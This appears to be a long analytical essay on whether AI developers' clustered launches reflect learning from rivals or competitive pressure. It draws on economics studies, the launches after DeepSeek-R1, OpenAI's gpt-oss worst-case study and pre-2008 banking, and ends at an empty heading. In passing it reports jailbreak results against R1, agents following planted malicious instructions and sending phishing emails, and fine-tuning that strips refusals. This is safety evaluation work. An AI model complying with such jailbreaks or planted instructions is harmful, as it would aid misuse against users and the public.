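Anthropic's chief executive believes that rivals respond to each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that competition also pushes standards down, that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that this company's lead speeds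 up the whole field.

He has an interest in his account being true, but a recent example fits it. Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI announced its own agreements with independent assessors in November 2026. The White House had also encouraged such steps, so Anthropic's example may not have been OpenAI's main reason.

Amodei still thinks halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that he now argues for slowing down, and that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced the pause, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*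 proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Shared standards would weaken the excuse that others are less careful, if the least careful developers adopted them too.

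## Telling learning from competitive pressure

When one launch follows another within a week, outsiders can't tell from the dates whether the second developer was learning from its rival, responding to competition, weighing how much harm its own launch would add, or finishing at about the same time by coincidence. Economists have faced this problem in studying investors, diners, kidney patients and drug companies, and at least one of their methods could work for AI.

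### Why clustered launches prove little

Developers buy chips from the same few suppliers, so a new generation of hardware lets several of them train larger models at about the same time. They read the same research and hire one another's staff, so better training methods spread quickly. Because a large model takes months to train and test, a developer that launches ten days after a rival must have planned most of the launch before the rival's model appeared. The rival's launch may have changed the date, the safeguards or the final decision to launch, but it can't have been the reason the developer built the model.

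A common cause can produce a burst of launches. Suppose new chips let six developers finish their models at random times within the same 90 days, and each launches as soon as its model is ready, regardless of what the others do. The average gap between launches would be 90 / 7, or about 13 days, and an observer might conclude that the developers were responding to each other. It is similarly unclear whether the launches that followed DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 were responses to rivals or had a common cause.

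The economist Charles Manski called a general version of this difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell whether a man's movements caused his reflection's or the reverse. Similarly, when members of a group behave alike, you can't tell from their behaviour alone whether they influence one another or merely resemble one another and face the same conditions. Zhang (2009) gives an example from medicine in *The Sound of Silence*. A classic study had suggested that doctors took up the antibiotic tetracycline because their colleagues did. When Van den Bulte and Lilien re-analysed the data in 2001, they found that marketing explained the pattern instead.

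To tell learning from competitive pressure, a researcher needs events that change what a developer knows without changing the competition it faces, or the reverse. Collecting more launch dates wouldn't help, because both learning and competitive pressure can produce bursts of launches.

### What each account predicts

Three simplified developers from the six-developer example each start at odds of 4 to 1 that their own model is safe. Each gets an ordinary alarm, which lowers the odds to 1 to 1. The normal launch threshold is 9 to 1, so each would withhold its model if it were acting alone. Then two rivals launch similar models, and everyone can infer that both had clear tests.

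One developer only learns from the two launches, which raise its odds to 16 to 1, so it launches. Another only fears losing customers. Its odds stay at 1 to 1 because it learns nothing from the launches, but it would now lose 5 by withholding its model. That lowers its threshold for launching to 0.67 to 1, so it launches too. The last considers only how much harm its launch would add. It thinks another dangerous model would do a tenth of the usual damage, so its threshold falls to 0.9 to 1 and it also launches. The table shows what each developer would do in other circumstances.

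| Event | Only learns | Only fears losing customers | Only compares added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals launch in the developer's own market | launch | launch | launch |
| Two rivals launch in a market where it sells nothing | launch | withhold | launch if attackers can use the rivals' models |
| The rivals then withdraw for a reason unrelated to safety | launch | withhold | withhold |
| The rivals then withdraw because they found a danger | withhold | withhold | withhold |
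| Two rivals publish clear tests but don't launch | launch | withhold | withhold |
| Two rivals launch, but its own alarm is 25 times as strong | withhold | withhold, unless the pressure is extreme | withhold, unless it would add almost no harm |

A rival's launch in a separate market would be a good way to tell learning from competitive pressure, because it gives the developer the same evidence about safety without taking any of its customers. But separate markets are hard to find. Developers of general-purpose models compete for almost every kind of customer, and companies that sell to different people may still compete for investors and researchers.

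A withdrawal helps distinguish learning from competitive pressure only if outsiders know the reason for it. Suppose a power shortage forces both rivals to switch off their models. The developer that only learns still believes what it inferred from their launches, so it goes ahead. The one that feared losing customers now has nobody to lose them to, so its threshold returns to 9 to 1. At odds of 1 to 1, it would hold back unless the empty market made a safe launch worth more than nine times as much as usual. If the rivals had instead withdrawn because they found a danger, all three developers would hold back, and outsiders could not tell them apart. The export-control directive that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was something like the power shortage, although rivals may have taken the directive itself as a sign of danger.

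News of a rival's test results, without a launch, changes beliefs before it changes anyone's sales. The system card for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published without a general release of the model, was partly news of this kind. Its findings about cyberattacks were alarming, so a developer that learned from them should have become more careful. But test results often mean a launch is near, and a competitor may hurry to launch first. In Qi's model, when a regulator imposes a waiting period before release, firms race to announce their products instead, and the products end up worse.

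Withholding a model after a very bad private finding fits every account, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose the developer's own finding divides the odds by 100 instead of 4. After two rival launches, the developer that only learns is at 0.64 to 1 and withholds. The one that fears losing customers is at 0.04 to 1, and it would launch only if withholding meant a loss of more than about 8.6, nearly as much as the loss of 9 from launching a dangerous model. A launch after such a finding would distinguish the accounts much better, because learning from two rivals couldn't justify it.

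Real developers presumably have several motives at once. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the same point about most real cases of people behaving alike. If a launch depends on both learning and pressure, as developer 2's did when withholding carried a penalty of 2, removing either would prevent it. A researcher who removed only one could therefore wrongly conclude that it was the only cause.

### Separating a choice from its consequences

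*Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues, 2014) used a field experiment with a Brazilian brokerage to distinguish between what people learn from a friend's decision and how they feel about what the friend ends up owning. The brokerage created a new investment and offered it to 150 pairs of clients who were friends or relatives. The minimum purchase was 2,000 reais, about half the median investor's monthly income. A broker phoned one member of each pair, and if that person wanted to buy, a lottery decided whether the purchase went through. The broker phoned the other member later the same day.

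The experiment's main results concern the 78 pairs in which the first investor wanted to buy. Of the second investors, 42% chose to buy when the broker told them nothing about their friend, 71% when they heard that their friend had wanted the investment but lost the lottery for it, and 93% when they heard that their friend had wanted it and got it. People in the middle group had a reason to think better of the investment, but their friend had no profits from it for them to envy. The rise from 42% to 71% is therefore the effect of learning, and the further rise to 93% is the effect of the friend owning the investment.

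A later survey supports this reading. Two-thirds of those who heard about their friend's choice said it had improved their opinion of the investment. Among those who bought after their friend had succeeded, 60% said that wanting the same return had been a significant factor, and 32% mentioned the fear of missing out. But 74% of the last group said their opinion had improved, against 57% of the middle group, so part of the apparent effect of ownership may be learning, although this difference was not statistically significant.

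Each group had only 24 to 28 people, and the standard errors imply that learning could have added between about 2 and 55 percentage points. Learning also seems to have influenced almost only people who rated their own financial knowledge as low. Hearing of a friend's choice raised purchases by 58 points among them and had no detectable effect on the others. AI developers employ specialists to test their models, so they may be less influenced by others' choices, unless they feel as unsure about a new model as a novice does about a mutual fund.

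No one will assign AI launches by lottery, but a chance event could also separate learning from competitive pressure. If a developer announces that it has approved a model, and a court order or a shortage of computing power then stops the launch, its rivals learn about the decision without losing any customers. Such cases will be rare, and the researcher would have to check that the obstacle had nothing to do with safety.

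### Attention and hidden information

A launch also draws attention to a product, and managers who had not thought about it for months may ask why their own company doesn't have one. To measure this kind of effect separately from learning, Cai, Chen and Fang (2007), in *Observational Learning*, ran an experiment in nine branches of a Beijing restaurant chain that served about 60 hot dishes. In five branches, some tables had a plaque naming the previous week's five bestselling dishes. In the other four, some tables had a plaque naming five "sample" dishes, which included the top three sellers but didn't identify them as such.

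At tables without a plaque, a top-five dish appeared on about 16% of bills. Telling diners which dishes were popular raised demand for those dishes by 13 to 18%, depending on the method of analysis, or by 13 to 20% in the final version of the paper (Cai, Chen and Fang, 2009). Naming the dishes without saying they were popular had no significant effect, so diners seem to have responded to the information about popularity rather than to being reminded of the dishes. They might also have wanted to eat what everyone else was eating, which Cai and colleagues thought unlikely but didn't test.

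Conley and Udry's study of pineapple farmers in Ghana suggests a simple check. The farmers changed how much fertiliser they used after seeing their neighbours' good and bad harvests. They didn't do this with a long-established crop, where they had nothing left to learn, so a shared cause such as the weather probably wasn't responsible. For AI developers, price cuts and harmless features could serve the same purpose as the long-established crop. If a developer copies a rival's new voice option as quickly as it copies a dangerous capability, learning about safety is probably not the reason for its speed.

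Patients who are offered a donor kidney face almost no competitive pressure to imitate one another, because nobody gains by making the same choice as the others. When a donor dies, the transplant system offers the kidney to one patient after another. Each patient knows that everyone ahead in the queue has refused it, but not why. Zhang studied 9,384 of these decisions in Texas. In 58 cases, two kidneys from the same donor were clinically identical on paper. On average, the kidney accepted sooner went to the 30th patient in the queue and the other went to the 45th.

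Zhang's method of sorting the kidneys creates part of that gap, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that early refusals put later patients off. Similarly, the higher of two dice averages about 4.5 and the lower about 2.5, although neither die influences the other. Zhang's more convincing evidence comes from comparing statistical models of the patients' decisions. A model in which all the patients knew of some defect missing from the data fitted much worse than one in which they drew conclusions from earlier refusals, although the comparison depends on the mathematical form Zhang chose for patients' information.

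In Zhang's simulations, patients made the right decision 97% of the time when they knew the concerns of those ahead of them, 89% when they knew only that the others had refused, and 88% when they ignored the refusals. Researchers could look for a similar natural comparison in AI when several cloud companies decide in turn whether to offer the same open-weight model, although these companies would be hosts rather than developers.

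### Sorting rivals by market and technology

The method that would transfer most easily to AI comes from the drug industry and needs no experiment. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 drug projects in the second phase of human trials between 1997 and 2014, and recorded whether companies abandoned them after a rival's project failed. A rival's failure leaves more of the market for other companies, which encourages them to continue, but it may also reveal that their own drug won't work.

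Krieger separated these effects by checking whether each failed project aimed at the same disease as another company's project, and whether it acted on the body in the same way. The table shows how a failure changed the rate at which other companies stopped their own projects over the next two quarters.

| Failed rival's project | Change in the rate of stopping |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | +109% |
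| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | no significant change |

Companies therefore responded mainly to what they learned about their technology from a competitor's failure. In the first row, they stopped more often even though they had lost a competitor. They sometimes gave the failure as their reason, as NewLink Genetics did when it stopped a melanoma trial after Incyte announced in 2018 that a similar cancer drug, epacodastat, had failed. Competition also mattered, but only in uncrowded markets, where companies were more likely to continue after a rival dropped a drug with a different mechanism.

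When Krieger put all the failures in a single category, the effect disappeared. A study of AI that treated every rival's launch as the same kind of event could miss an effect for the same reason.

The main alternative explanation is that similar drugs fail together because they share a flaw, even if companies don't learn of each other's failures. Krieger found no rise in abandoned projects in the three quarters before a rival's announcement, which suggests that the news itself mattered. The same check would be more important for AI, where new chips and methods reach every developer at once. Krieger also found that projects in the third and final phase of trials didn't respond to second-phase failures, presumably because their owners already had better evidence of their own. By analogy, a developer that has tested its model thoroughly should pay less attention to a rival's launch.

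To use this design, researchers would sort AI launches by market and by technical similarity. If a rival sold an equally capable model only to government agencies, a developer that sells to consumers could learn about safety from the launch but would face little competitive pressure. A much weaker but cheaper consumer chatbot would put more pressure on that developer but provide little information about safety. If developers responded mainly to the government model, they would probably be learning, and if they responded mainly to the cheap chatbot, they would probably be reacting to competition.

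Drug development differs from AI development in two important ways. Drug companies have to register their trials and usually announce when they stop them, while AI developers can shelve a model without telling anyone. A failed trial also usually produces a result, whereas rivals may learn from a launch only that the developer decided to go ahead. Evidence that AI developers learn from each other's failures therefore wouldn't establish that they also follow each other's launches.

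### A study of AI developers

Public dates can't show what a developer believed, so a proper test would need internal records. For every major launch by a rival, researchers would collect four things from each developer with a similar model in preparation:

- its estimate of the chance that its own model is dangerous, dated shortly before the rival's launch and again a week or two later
- the results of its own tests up to each of those dates
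- its planned launch date, every later change to that date, and the actual date
- the safeguards it had planned and those it had in place at launch

Knowing when a developer had planned to launch would filter out many coincidences in timing. If a developer chose 14 May before a rival launched on 5 May, and then launched on 14 May as planned, the rival's launch didn't change the timing, though it could still have affected the safeguards or kept the developer from cancelling.

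If a developer learned from a rival's launch, its risk estimate would change even though it had no new test results of its own. In the six-developer example, a developer with an alarm should raise its estimate of safety from 50% to 80% after one informative launch. If the estimate stayed at 50% and the developer moved its own launch a month earlier, competitive pressure would be the better explanation, especially if this happened mainly when the two companies shared customers. Under the baseline account, the developer would still consider its model dangerous but would lower its estimate of the harm that releasing it would add. It would then weaken its safeguards towards the rival's level, but not if the rival's were just as strong.

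The risk estimate could change whether developers were learning well or had fallen into a cascade. In a cascade, they would launch as readily after ordinary alarms as after clears, and if they reasoned correctly, their estimates would stop changing once the cascade began. If their estimates kept changing by the same amount after every launch, that would suggest they were mistaking copied decisions for independent tests. The case for treating launches as good evidence would be stronger if estimates depended on how much testing a rival had published or how its model had behaved in use.

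Written risk estimates may be unreliable, because staff who know that the company wants to launch may find reasons to lower them. Estimates from people who don't know the schedule would help. Researchers could also look at choices that affect the staff who make them, as they have done with the homes bankers bought for themselves before the 2008 crisis. As another check, a small experiment could have outside assessors all grade the same file of test results, half of them after hearing that a rival had launched a similar model. This would measure how individual assessors reason, which may differ from how a company decides.

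The developers hold most of the records. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group probably have the risk assessments, but the public doesn't know whether either company writes down numerical estimates often enough. Anthropic's Risk Reports are months apart, so several rivals may release models between one report and the next. Outside evaluators with employee-like access may see some of the material, but they would need permission to use launch schedules, which are commercially sensitive. Cloud companies and large customers that prepare for launches probably know some of the planned dates. A regulator or court with the power to demand documents could obtain the rest, though perhaps only after something had gone wrong.

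Even a dozen rival launches might be enough to detect a consistent change in one developer's beliefs. If launches had no effect and the developer's estimate of danger was equally likely to rise or fall after each one, the estimate would fall after ten or more of the twelve only about 2% of the time. Adding more developers would help less than it seems, because six companies reacting to the same twelve launches also see the same news, buy the same chips and read the same papers.

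## Launches that followed DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. Other developers launched similar models within days, and in August OpenAI released an open-weight model of its own. The evidence about these launches includes more than their dates, because some of these developers had announced their plans beforehand and OpenAI later explained part of its reasoning.

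DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model. DeepSeek also allowed other developers to train their models on R1's answers, a practice called distillation. It had previously used its own licence, and TechNode (2025) reports that it switched because developers took longer to understand non-standard terms. *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1* (Zheng, 2025) reports that a million tokens of R1's output (tokens are the word fragments that models process) cost $2.20, against $60 for o1, the OpenAI model whose performance DeepSeek claimed to have matched. R1's licence and price gave rivals reason to worry about it whether or not it was safe.

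The table lists the main launches of the next seven months.

| Date in 2025 | Model | Weights | Planned before R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | closed | yes |
| 21 January | a Google DeepMind model | closed | almost certainly |
| 31 January | OpenAI's o3-mini | closed | yes |
| July | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | open | unknown |
| by August | Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking | open | unknown |
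| 5 August | OpenAI's gpt-oss | open | no known plan |

### The first eleven days

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi k1.5 slightly more than an hour after R1, Zheng reports. That was too little time to build and test a model in response. Longport, an investors' news feed, describes k1.5 as the third monthly upgrade in a series that began in November 2024. Moonshot may still have chosen the day with DeepSeek in mind, because rivals knew that R1 was coming. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article about a preview version, reports that DeepSeek had already promised to release the model openly but gave no date. R1 could also have affected how quickly Moonshot widened access. By 25 January anyone could use k1.5 without limits, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025).

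OpenAI had planned the launch of o3-mini before R1 came out, though it looks more like a reaction. OpenAI had announced the model in December and intended to launch it around the end of January, Quartz reported at the time. On 17 January, three days before R1, Sam Altman thanked the outside researchers who had tested o3-mini for safety and said that OpenAI had finalised a version and would ship it in "a couple of weeks", in a post reproduced by Windows Central. OpenAI launched it exactly two weeks after that post.

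In between, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's chart of free apps, and Altman responded on 27 January. He called R1 impressive, welcomed the new competitor and wrote "we will pull up some releases", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek 'impressive'*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) repeats a Wired report that R1 led OpenAI to bring o3-mini forward. Given the plan of 17 January, the release can hardly have moved by more than a few days.

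OpenAI (2025) did not mention R1 when it launched o3-mini. It said it had assessed the model's risks the same way as o1's, with its own evaluations and external red-teaming. It also gave free users a reasoning model for the first time and tripled the message limit for many paying users. These changes may have been a response to DeepSeek's free app, but OpenAI could have planned them earlier.

R1 was also poor evidence on whether models this capable were safe to launch, because the public already had access to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. Its *o3-mini* page lists o1 and o3-mini at 141, R1 at 139 and the Google DeepMind model of 21 January at 134. R1 differed from o1 in its very low price and in having weights that anyone could download, so if a deployment cascade did start with R1, it would have concerned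 the safety of releasing the weights of models this capable.

### What rivals could know about R1's risks

Early testing gave rivals little reason to treat R1 as a safe example. On 31 January, the day o3-mini launched, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that an automated attack had made R1 comply with all 50 prompts they drew at random from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The test cost less than $50. OpenAI's o1 blocked most of the attacks.

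R1 was not much worse than an open-weight model already in use, though. Futurism notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 failed 96% of the time in the same comparison, a difference of two prompts out of 50. The test also measured how easily users could get past R1's refusals, not how much its answers would help a criminal. A weak model may answer every question about weapons without giving enough useful information to help someone build one.

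The US government's evaluation came eight months later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested R1, an update called R1-0528 and a newer DeepSeek model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, and some sent phishing emails in a simulation. The Commerce Secretary presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates", so the government had an interest in the result, but the jailbreak figure is close to Cisco's earlier finding.

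These findings don't seem to have deterred many people. CAISI also reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% after January 2025.

Because R1's weights were public, rivals with enough staff and computers could also test the model themselves. Followers of an open-weight release can generate much of the evidence they could not get from the launch alone, so the cascade account fits these releases less well than hosted ones.

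### How OpenAI came to release open weights

R1 influenced OpenAI most clearly on openness. On 31 January a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing more of its research. He replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it wasn't the highest priority, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He also expected OpenAI's lead over its rivals to shrink. In the same session he credited R1 with persuading the company to show users more of its models' reasoning, which was a lesson about what users liked.

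By the start of April, OpenAI had committed to releasing an open model. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day*, attributed the change only partly to DeepSeek. OpenAI planned to release the model in July, but on 11 July Altman announced a delay for further safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo.

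According to the news aggregator Particle News' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2 that same week, and the delay was OpenAI's second in four weeks. If competitive pressure had been overwhelming, or if OpenAI had stopped caring about its own evidence, it would not have delayed the launch to run more tests. But Altman described extra checks, not an alarming result, so this isn't a case of a developer delaying because of a warning sign while a rival launched. A company may also have commercial reasons to keep working on a model that has just been overtaken.

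### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, along with a study of how dangerous an attacker could make it. Earlier open releases came with figures on how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this was the wrong test, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The OpenAI team therefore trained gpt-oss further themselves, as an attacker would. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, who could do this further training but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

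OpenAI first rewarded the larger version of gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. It then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and teaching it to search the web, and in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles of the kind set in competitions. OpenAI compared the results with o3, its closed model, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. For biology, it also compared them with three open-weight models from China: R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

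| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | one point ahead on one of OpenAI's tests, behind on the rest | level or behind |
| Chinese open-weight models | generally ahead, often narrowly | no comparison |

An outside group, SecureBio, ran further biology tests and found that the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1-0528. The training barely improved gpt-oss's cybersecurity performance. No version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and neither did o3.

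OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with the Chinese models errs in both directions. OpenAI did not retrain the Chinese models as an attacker would, so it underestimated what people could already do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. But its most reassuring finding, that some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests, applies to gpt-oss as released and without web access, which is not the worst case.

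Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions those results informed. The first was whether an attacker could push the model to the High threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached it, even after the hostile training. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave this question more weight than in earlier launches because it would have few ways to intervene afterwards.

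This is the best public evidence that DeepSeek's releases influenced another developer's decision. OpenAI used R1-0528 as a baseline for what attackers already had, and did not argue that R1's release had shown such models to be harmless. OpenAI also did not need the baseline to excuse a dangerous model, since gpt-oss had passed the absolute test too. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company would have done if gpt-oss had crossed the High threshold while an equally capable Chinese model was already available.

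Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking changed the baseline while OpenAI was still measuring it, and they came out too late for SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues warn that risk could creep up across successive open releases, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as risk relative to existing models.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Edge Singapore reports that the release came ahead of an expected launch by DeepSeek, and that Alibaba released a reasoning version of its closed Qwen3-Max in the same week. A company can't learn from a launch that hasn't happened, but the competition account predicts that it will hurry to release a model before a rival does. The pattern also resembles the race to be first in Qi's model.

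DeepSeek's V4 Pro followed in the spring. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that it trailed the leading American models by about eight months, while DeepSeek's own published results suggested a gap of two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public. A developer that took its baseline from DeepSeek's figures would therefore have overestimated the capabilities attackers could already download by about half a year of progress.

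Moonshot's Kimi K3 rattled Silicon Valley when it debuted in July 2026 because it approached the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The American response was an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open-weight models with the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia and Palantir, and had 235 by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend.

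The letter urged Washington not to restrict open weights, mainly for the sake of American leadership, but it also argued that openness makes AI safer. According to the letter, closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights let a wide community look for flaws and build safeguards. The strength of this argument doesn't depend on whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had released anything. Some signatories also stood to gain. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips.

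Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Dario Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban. He asked for controls on chip sales to authoritarian countries, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. This position also suits Anthropic's business, since the company sells access to closed models.

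The two sides disagree mainly about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei expects biology to favour the attacker, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while even a successful vaccination campaign takes years. He wants pre-release testing to settle such questions. The letter's argument is stronger for software, where defenders can fix a flaw soon after they find it.

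At least one Chinese developer has moved towards testing before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 before offering wider access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped to write the paper, so it is describing its own conduct. Still, it could have cited many rivals' releases to justify skipping those steps.

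### Releases that nobody can undo

Because nobody can recall open weights, a follower should need stronger evidence to release them than to host a model. Suppose that in the six-developer example a developer can withdraw a dangerous hosted model after a third of the harm has occurred, and so loses 3 instead of 9. The launch threshold then falls to 3 to 1 for hosting but stays at 9 to 1 for releasing weights.

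After one rival's launch, the public odds of safety are 16 to 1. For a developer that gets an alarm, the odds are 4 to 1, so it should host its model but not release the weights. It would also have hosted the model after a clear, so the next developer learns nothing from its hosted launch. If it releases the weights, rivals can infer that it got a clear. An open release is therefore better evidence of safety than a hosted launch, and a developer that releases its weights because several rivals have hosted similar models is relying on decisions that met a lower standard.

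That reasoning depends on the developer bearing the loss. Tse and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, the developer can't see how people use them or trace misuse to its source. A company that expects nobody to connect it with the harm may act as if it stood to lose 3, or nothing. Its open release would then be no better evidence than a hosted one.

Late evidence is also less useful when a release can't be reversed. In the example with two clears and four alarms, suppose somebody publishes all the results after the sixth launch. The odds of safety fall to 1 to 4, and six developers who hosted their models would switch the models off. If they had released the weights instead, publishing the results could still prevent a seventh release, but the first six models would remain in circulation.

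Developers also cannot count on an open-weight model's safeguards lasting. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Only one capable team has to do this, because it can share the altered model with people who lack the skill. Some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. The framework therefore recommends that developers judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and treat it as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one.

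Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising, since nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never learned, but the filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as a similar one trained without that reduction.

These are good reasons to host a model first and release the weights later, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. The developer accepts a delay but can still change its mind about releasing the weights. For a follower, though, the delay may be a competitive disadvantage, and holding back looks less useful when a rival's weights are already out.

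### Which accounts fit

Competition is the motive that developers have most often stated in public. Altman's promise to bring releases forward and his remark about a shrinking lead were both about rivals. Competition probably had little effect on launch dates in January 2025, when k1.5 and o3-mini were nearly ready anyway. It had more effect on the choice to release weights at all, since OpenAI had no known plan for an open language model before R1 and released one within seven months.

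The baseline account has less evidence, but that evidence is more specific, because OpenAI measured rivals' models and said the comparison contributed to its decision.

No developer in this sequence is on record as citing R1's launch as a sign that similar models were safe. A company might well keep such reasoning to itself, so its absence from press releases proves little. OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence. Developers in a cascade have little reason to pay for tests, yet OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more testing and ran a costly simulated attack. OpenAI's study also compared models only by their test scores, whereas a developer learning from its rivals would have looked at what had happened in the six months since people began using R1.

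A deployment cascade also requires a developer to launch despite warning signs, and none are publicly known for these launches. OpenAI's tests put gpt-oss below its threshold, so the company would have had grounds to release it even without DeepSeek. There is no comparable account of what Moonshot and Alibaba found before releasing Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, or of how much R1 influenced them. Either could have had doubts and been reassured by DeepSeek's release. The list of launches also omits any developer that shelved an open-weight model after bad results without announcing it.

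## Risk acceptance among banks before the 2008 crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, a US government commission read bankers' emails, collected confidential test results and questioned chief executives in public. Outsiders lack such records about AI developers. The bank records make the mortgage boom probably the best-documented case of companies accepting a risk while their rivals accepted it too.

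The risk came from securities built out of home loans. An investment bank bought thousands of mortgages, many of them subprime, or made to borrowers with poor credit. It pooled the loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. It divided each pool into layers, called tranches, and the bottom layer took the first losses, so the top one looked very safe. Banks then pooled tranches from many different deals into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and divided those into layers as well. The "super-senior" layer of a CDO was in theory the safest of all. The layering protected investors in the top layers as long as only a few borrowers defaulted at a time. But many borrowers had been counting on higher house prices to refinance their loans, so when prices fell across the country, many defaulted at once. Prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then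 fell by more than 30% by 2011.

### What banks could see of one another

A bank could see that its rivals were making and selling these securities, but it couldn't see what their tests had shown. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Final Report* describes Clayton Holdings, which banks hired to check samples of loans before they bought a pool. From January 2006 to June 2007, Clayton rejected 28% of the loans it checked because they broke the lending guidelines and had no other strengths to make up for it. The banks bought 39% of the rejected loans anyway.

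| Bank | Loans Clayton rejected | Share of rejected loans the bank accepted anyway |
|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan | 27% | 51% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% |
| Lehman Brothers | 26% | 37% |
| Citigroup | 42% | 31% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% |
| All banks in the sample | 28% | 39% |

Investors never saw these figures. The documents that came with the securities warned that a substantial number of loans might be exceptions to the guidelines, but didn't give how many loans the bank had checked or how many had failed. Clayton's president, Keith Johnson, told the commission that he had offered the data to the rating agencies, which graded the securities for safety. He said they called the data "great" but turned it down because they would lose business if they gave lower ratings.

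Banks also knew little about how much of the risk their rivals had kept. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Early 2007*, a chapter of the same report, new accounting rules first revealed in spring 2007 that many firms still held large amounts of what they had supposedly sold. Before then, a rival's activity was poor evidence that mortgages were safe, because a bank that sold every security it made could profit even from bad loans. Competitors couldn't tell such a bank from one that had kept a large stake and so had more reason to care about the loans' quality.

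Buying a rejected loan looks much like releasing a model after an alarm. Johnson thought banks often did it because a lender whose loans they refused might sell to a competitor instead. His colleague Vicki Beal had a more innocent explanation. She said some banks had added stricter guidelines of their own, so more loans failed and more deserved a second look. The banks refused 61% of the loans that Clayton rejected. In a full cascade they would have bought nearly all of them, so the tests still affected which loans they bought. But we can't tell from the figures whether any test result could have persuaded a bank to leave the market.

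### Competition for returns and market share

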